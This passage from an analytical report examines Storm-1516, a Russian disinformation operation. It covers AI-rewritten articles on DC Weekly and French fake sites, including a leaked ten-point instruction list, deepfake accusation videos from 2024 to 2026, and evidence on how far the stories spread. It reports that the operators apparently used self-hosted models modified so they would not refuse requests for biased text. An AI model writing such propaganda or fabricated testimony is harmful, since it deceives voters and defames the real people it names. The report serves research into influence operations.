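Wack and colleagues interpreted the rise in entropy as greater diversity, and found it with every number of topics they tried between 4 and 48. But they averaged the entropy of individual articles, which measures how much each article mixes topics. A site that ran one article on each of 28 subjects would score zero despite its range. With natural logarithms, the rise is equivalent to going from roughly 1.3 to 1.6 equally weighted topics per article. The standard instructions could have caused some of the rise, since inserting drug companies into a story about Gaza adds a topic without widening the site's coverage. The change of sources is more direct evidence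 of breadth. AI could translate Russian state media and give mainstream American reports a new slant, so the operators no longer depended on a few sites that already shared their views.

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, less than three weeks after the switch, would have changed the news on any site. Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and still found a sizeable increase in coverage of guns and crime. Fox News may have run more crime stories than DC Weekly's old sources. The researchers accepted that the new mix of topics could be an accidental result of adopting AI rather than a deliberate choice.

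The last part of the study was a survey experiment whose plan the researchers had registered in advance. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and recruited 892 American adults online, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. They excluded eight people who finished in under ninety seconds and four who failed an attention check, leaving 880. Participants read material from one period or the other, then rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

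Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The website's credibility was almost the same in the two groups, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). AI did not reduce people's willingness to share the articles. After it began using AI, the site published far more articles, and those tested were roughly as persuasive as the earlier ones taken from established partisan outlets. The experiment used only ten articles from each period, all on one subject, so it can't show that this held across the whole site.

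Nearly all of the 22,889 articles were background material that made DC Weekly look like a real news outlet. Ten of the twelve invented scandals that Linvill and Warren first listed appeared there during the study period. A model may have written DC Weekly's versions of some of them, but someone still had to choose a target and produce a video. The Prince Andrew story, one of the two most widely shared, ran on 31 August, almost three weeks before the switch, so the operation could spread a story without AI-written news around it.

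### The French sites

In 2023, Linvill and Warren called DC Weekly "a beta test of what is to come". *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines later activity in France. It compares 2,646 articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 fake news sites attributed to Storm-1516 and its website network with 2,385 articles by human journalists at French newspapers.

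Icard and colleagues used a language model to search the fake sites' articles for leftover instructions and other traces of AI. It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total, spread across 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained AI-generated comments on the writing task, 81 contained an AI's claim to be some kind of expert, and 42 had stray English in the French text. Icard and colleagues call these figures approximate because they did not check them against human judgements. Some of the stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe by email, could also have come from an ordinary website template.

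One article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opened with a ten-point checklist of the operators' instructions. They told the model to rewrite a source article in French, avoid mentioning other media, condemn President Macron and President Zelensky, criticise Ukraine's military leadership and write positively about Vladimir Putin. The model had marked whether each instruction was followed. The aims, to hide where the article came from and add a political slant, closely resemble those at DC Weekly.

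The rest of the collection fits the checklist. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average fake article but 32% of the average newspaper article. About 10% of the fake articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper ones. Human propagandists might also quote few people and reuse their own text, so these differences are weaker evidence of AI than the leaked instructions.

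The operators also seem to have changed their tools. Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, had concluded that they ran versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines, probably including some that other developers had modified so that they wouldn't refuse requests. Icard and colleagues tested that conclusion using the fact that language models tend to make fewer changes when rewriting AI text than human text. They measured similarity as 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits between the original and the rewrite and L is the length of the longer text.

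All three suspected Llama models changed the fake articles less than the newspaper articles, as predicted. So did two related models that Insikt Group had not suspected, Mistral and Zephyr, and the gap was widest for Mistral. Qwen and Gemma did not follow the pattern. The results support the conclusion that AI wrote the articles, but do not show which model. If Insikt Group is right about the self-hosted models, no AI company can cut off the operators' access, and a modified model is less likely to refuse a request for biased text, as DC Weekly's model once did.

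### AI witnesses in 2026

Microsoft's analysts recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from Storm-1516 in the first three months of 2026, more than ten a day, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026). The Hub had counted at least 52 stories in roughly fourteen months up to October 2024. One story can have many videos, but the increase is too large to be explained by that difference alone. The Ukrainian Week also reports that the operation still uses actors, most of them filmed in Saint Petersburg, and that AI generates the faces in some cases. The article doesn't explain how much of a video had to be artificial for Microsoft to count it.

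In October 2026, a story similar to the one about Walz appeared about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. Talarico had taught at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos in which a man said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him there in 2012. Lewis was a real former pupil, as Metro was in the Walz case. He told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never abused him, and that the video was "very bad AI". He suspected that someone had made it from pictures and posts on his Facebook page.

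The signs of AI are consistent in this case. A detector from the company Hive rated the videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories noticed that the lips did not fully match the words, the voice was monotone, and the man's body and the background stayed unusually still. That stillness fits Lewis's explanation, because software that animates a photograph may move little except the face. According to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), Graphika, which tracks influence operations, judged the videos "very likely" deepfakes and attributed them to Storm-1516 with high confidence. Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also attributed them to the operation.

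*Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) quotes Linvill as saying, "The story is recycled." The performer was different, but the script had hardly changed in two years: a Democrat who used to teach, a real pupil's name and an accusation made straight to the camera shortly before an election.

95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a fake newscast about another target, Ohio Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown. The video used the name and picture of Brown's former intern Haya Akbik, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". It appears to include some AI manipulation, but the evidence that AI made all of it is weaker than in the Talarico case. After a classified briefing on 21 October, Senator Mark Warner named Talarico and Jon Ossoff,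 a Democratic senator from Georgia, as targets of AI-generated disinformation.

AI witnesses make the operation harder to trace, because reporters can't track down a generated face as they did the Cartier performer. Using a real person's identity carries a different risk, because that person can deny the story, as Lewis did the day after the videos appeared.

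## How far did the stories spread, and did they affect the election?

Several of Storm-1516's stories drew millions of views, and members of Congress repeated at least one of them. It is unknown whether the stories changed any votes. Researchers could count posts with monitoring software and see how many views each post had, but neither figure shows who was watching or what they thought. On X, one person can generate several views of the same post, and scrolling past it may count as a view. Measuring belief takes a survey, such as the experiment on DC Weekly's articles, but that experiment did not measure votes. To find an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw a story with similar people who didn't, and nobody seems to have done this for the 2024 videos.

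### Counting posts in 2023

Linvill and Warren counted English-language posts about the first twelve stories by searching for keyword combinations in Sprinklr, a commercial tool for monitoring social media. Sprinklr collected posts from X, Reddit, YouTube, the Russian network VK, and parts of Instagram and Facebook.

They called the results "extremely conservative" minimums. The counts left out other languages, posts made after a story's first month and posts that didn't match the keywords. They also left out TikTok, where one Russian-language post about Cartier had more than 1.5 million views.

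Even a low count of posts can exaggerate support for a story, because a keyword search also finds posts mocking or debunking it. The count may also exaggerate how many people spread the story independently. One X account, Megatron, got about 10,000 reposts for the Cartier story. If the Hub's minimum of 20,000 posts included reposts, that account could have been responsible for about half of them.

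Linvill and Warren wrote that most of the twelve stories "were shared thousands of times", but the minimum counts they gave reach a thousand posts for only six. The views they recorded varied even more. The table compares views of the original YouTube videos, as of December 2023, with views of one X post about each story, which Linvill and Warren chose as an example.

| Story | Views of the original video | Views of the example post |
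|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's yachts | 35,000 | 4.2 million |
| Zelenska at Cartier | 58,000 | 1.3 million |
| Attack on the German embassy | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| Assault by NATO servicemen | 8,500 | 3,581 |
| Murderer of Swedish football fans | 5,200 | 626 |

The most popular of these videos had about eleven times as many views as the least popular, while the most viewed example post had several thousand times as many as the least viewed. The examples were not a random sample, but they suggest that a story's reach depended much more on who shared it than on how many people found the original video. Four of the twelve videos had between 7,800 and 8,500 views each, on channels with as few as seven subscribers. Someone may have bought those views, or they may have come from readers of the websites that carried the stories.

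Linvill and Warren wrote that DC Weekly's own part in spreading each story was "impossible to measure with confidence". In an article quoted by the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that fabricated stories from Dougan's network had received more than 37 million views worldwide. Of these, 1.3 million were for a false story that Zelensky had bought King Charles's estate. The total counts views rather than people, and it is not limited to Storm-1516 because Dougan's sites also carried material from other Russian groups.

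### The yachts

The yacht story got further into American politics than any other early story. The video claimed that two associates of Zelensky, the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir, had secretly bought the yachts Lucky Me and My Legacy for him. Brokers involved in the sales denied it, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The X post with 4.2 million views cited The Islander, one of the websites that had carried the story. Readers therefore saw the name of a publication instead of an unknown YouTube channel with 128 subscribers, which is the purpose of laundering.

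J. D. Vance, then a senator, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then in the House of Representatives, also shared it. Both could vote on the aid, which makes this the operation's most important known success. But Vance had opposed aid to Ukraine since his 2022 Senate campaign, so the story gave him another argument against it.

### The election videos

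The Hub had counted at least 52 stories by October 2024, but that count doesn't show how many people saw them. Warren and colleagues wrote that the campaign had "several viral successes", which implies that most of the stories spread less widely.

One success was the hit-and-run story about Harris. The clips appeared on 4 September 2024, with an actor who called herself Alicia Brown. Posts by right-leaning users citing the story drew millions of views, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign*.

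The Metro video about Walz reportedly had 4.3 million views before it disappeared from X. Black Insurrectionist's posts about Walz reportedly had 33 million views, but no public evidence connects that account to Russia. Adding the two figures would overstate the Russian campaign's reach, because most of the views were of posts by an American. Some of the 33 million views may have been of the clip from Dougan's interview, which the account also posted, but the total does not show how many.

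Three later videos were about the voting itself. In October, one appeared to show a person opening postal ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up those marked for Trump, but the ballots were fake. In a video on 31 October, a man who said he was from Haiti claimed he had voted for Harris in one Georgia county and was on his way to vote in another. On election day, a video claimed that two Harris supporters had assaulted a Trump voter at a polling place in Wisconsin. Tuquero reports that researchers attributed all three to Storm-1516.

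### A hundred dollars for a post

The Georgia video shows how the operation could pay to reach Americans. Tuquero names AlphaFox as the X account that first shared it. The Massachusetts man who ran the account told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, had paid him $100 to post the video. Boikov had paid him about ten other times. The man had not checked any of the video's claims.

Before that interview, the person behind the account that Linvill had identified as the first to share the video, presumably also AlphaFox, had given a more innocent explanation. Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024), an NPR story, quotes them as saying they had seen the video on Telegram and had deleted their post because they weren't sure it was accurate. Both explanations could be true if Boikov had sent the video by Telegram, but the person hadn't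 mentioned the money in the earlier one.

Boikov, who calls himself "Aussie Cossack", was living in the Russian consulate in Sydney, where he had taken refuge after assaulting a pro-Ukrainian protester in late 2022. Warren and Linvill found that he was prominent in Storm-1516's distribution network. Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* also calls him one of the biggest influencers for many of Storm-1516's campaigns until X suspended him shortly before the election. A person with knowledge of the matter confirmed to CNN that Boikov had sent the Massachusetts man several payments, partly supporting the man's account. The payments do not show where Boikov got the money or who gave him the video.

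Other intermediaries seem to have done similar work. Gnida Project describes a screen recording in which an influencer accidentally showed the chat where he had received a Storm-1516 video. The sender was an account called Vladimir Putin News, which had 283,000 followers. Other researchers traced the account to a blogger in Pakistan, and Gnida Project thinks the blogger was a middleman with no direct connection to the people running the operation. An influencer could spread a video that had passed through several people without knowing who had made it.

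Paid posts also make the figures on reach harder to interpret. AlphaFox was a real American with a real audience, so a count of posts would not distinguish his from those of people who simply believed the story. Hock writes that Storm-1516's influencers brought it "significant reach in some cases", but gives no figures.

Linvill told NPR that the stories spread partly because the operators had worked to build connections with real people, but that "it is also true that people are now primed" for such stories. The Georgia video drew on existing claims about Haitians and about immigrants voting illegally. Many people who shared it may have already believed something similar, which would have made the video easier to spread but less likely to change their minds.

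### Rebuttals and the platforms

Officials answered the last videos quickly. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the Haitian video "obviously fake" on the day it appeared. The next day, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies said jointly that Russian influence actors had made it. The agencies had also responded to the Bucks County video within a day, but six days had passed before an intelligence official briefed reporters on the Metro video. Linvill said the intelligence agencies had improved in 2024 by identifying Russian disinformation "quickly and directly".

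It's unclear how much the rebuttals helped. The Georgia video kept spreading, mainly on X, and Raffensperger publicly asked X's owner, Elon Musk, and the heads of other platforms to remove it. Facebook added labels saying US intelligence officials had traced the video to Russia. X said the posts broke its election rules and that it was taking action. It had also suspended another account that had posted the video. On election day it suspended several more accounts that had shared Storm-1516 videos, but did not confirm why.

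Linvill told Tuquero that the platforms were best placed to act "but unfortunately have pulled back from their responsibilities". He singled out X, calling its hands-off approach since Musk bought it in 2022 "disappointing". X did act against Boikov and others in the final days of the campaign, but most of the videos had already spread by then.

A later case supports Linvill's criticism better. Bloomberg found that one X account, Johnny Midnight, had published almost 60 of the operation's stories, more than any other account. It had over 630,000 followers and a paid blue tick, which makes posts more visible. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment, according to Meduza.

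### "Only a marginal role"

On 8 November 2024, three days after the vote, Tuquero reported Linvill's view that Russian influence had played "only a marginal role" and was "one of 1,000 factors" behind Trump's victory. In an email on 7 November, Linvill had called Russia's late effort to prepare people to doubt a Trump defeat "ultimately moot". After the vote, he said the operation's new material was "all about Ukraine", and he compared the Russians to lobbyists who wanted the issue at the top of Trump's agenda.

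Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Tuquero that it was "not possible to tell" whether such campaigns made a tangible difference to how people voted, though she was confident that Storm-1516 had "further muddied the information environment". Linvill went further by judging the size of the effect, which he called "marginal", but he gave no calculation and was talking about Russian influence in general rather than this one operation.

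There are still good reasons to think he was right that Russia did not decide the election. Trump won all seven battleground states, and the videos would have had to tip at least three of them to change the result. They also seem to have spread mostly among people who were unlikely to vote for Harris anyway. Linvill and Warren had noticed in 2023 that the Cartier story circulated mainly in communities already inclined to believe it, and the hit-and-run story spread through right-leaning accounts. The videos about election fraud came late and targeted trust in the count, which became less of an issue once Trump won.

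The stories could still have had a smaller effect. A false story can encourage a committed supporter to vote, or discourage someone on the other side, without changing which candidate either prefers. View counts can't detect either effect. "Marginal" is therefore a reasonable judgement about whether Russia changed the winner, but not a measurement of how many votes it affected.

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said after the election that malicious activity had no material effect on the security and integrity of election infrastructure. That finding concerned the voting system and did not cover whether the videos persuaded any voters.

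Linvill and Warren had been less careful in 2023 about the stories' effect on belief. They wrote that the spread of Storm-1516's stories "erodes trust in institutions" and serves Russia's aim of weakening support for Ukraine, though they had measured posts and views, not trust. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence about the stories' effect on votes.

### Hungary and the 2026 midterms

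The Hub returned to the question of distribution just before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) described a campaign against the opposition leader Péter Magyar and his party, TISZA. Euronews' *Russian propaganda unit targets Hungary's elections* (2026) reported that one of the stories linked to Storm-1516 falsely claimed Magyar planned to bring back conscription.

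Murray and colleagues found fake news outlets and influencers who had probably been paid, as in 2024. A newer tactic was to use commercial marketing accounts linked to Africa. Defense One (2026) reports that the Hub found 36 such accounts on TikTok, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers. They posted promotional material until January 2026, then switched to political content that matched Russian narratives.

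Unlike Woke Martin in 2023, the marketing accounts already had an audience. Together they had between 360,000 and 2.9 million followers, counting people once for each account they followed. But people who followed an account for its promotions may have ignored its political posts, and many may not have been Hungarian voters, given the links to Africa.

The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, judged that the reach and impact of the Russian effort had so far been limited, at least compared with disinformation from Viktor Orbán's own government. Orbán then lost to Magyar. In Moldova the previous September, the governing party had kept its majority with 50.2% of the vote, although Storm-1516's operators had launched at least 175 websites before the election. These results show that the operation can't reliably produce the outcome it wants, but neither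 they nor Trump's victory shows whether it had an effect.

Most of the figures published in 2026 measure the operation's output rather than its audience. Bloomberg counted more than 190 stories since August 2023, and found that the operation produced them twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 videos in the same quarter. View counts still come from individual posts, such as one about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, which had at least 2.3 million views according to The Ukrainian Week. Such counts may miss people who get the stories from AI models, which the magazine says can repeat a false story after a search engine has indexed the fake site that published it.

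In the two weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, Storm-1516 released fake videos about three Democratic Senate candidates: James Talarico, Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the videos about Brown and Jackson dubbed synthetic voices over real local news broadcasts. When Linvill called the Talarico story "recycled", he was describing its script, not its effect on voters. He does not seem to have publicly estimated the operation's influence on the midterms, or to have revised his view that Russia's role in 2024 was marginal.
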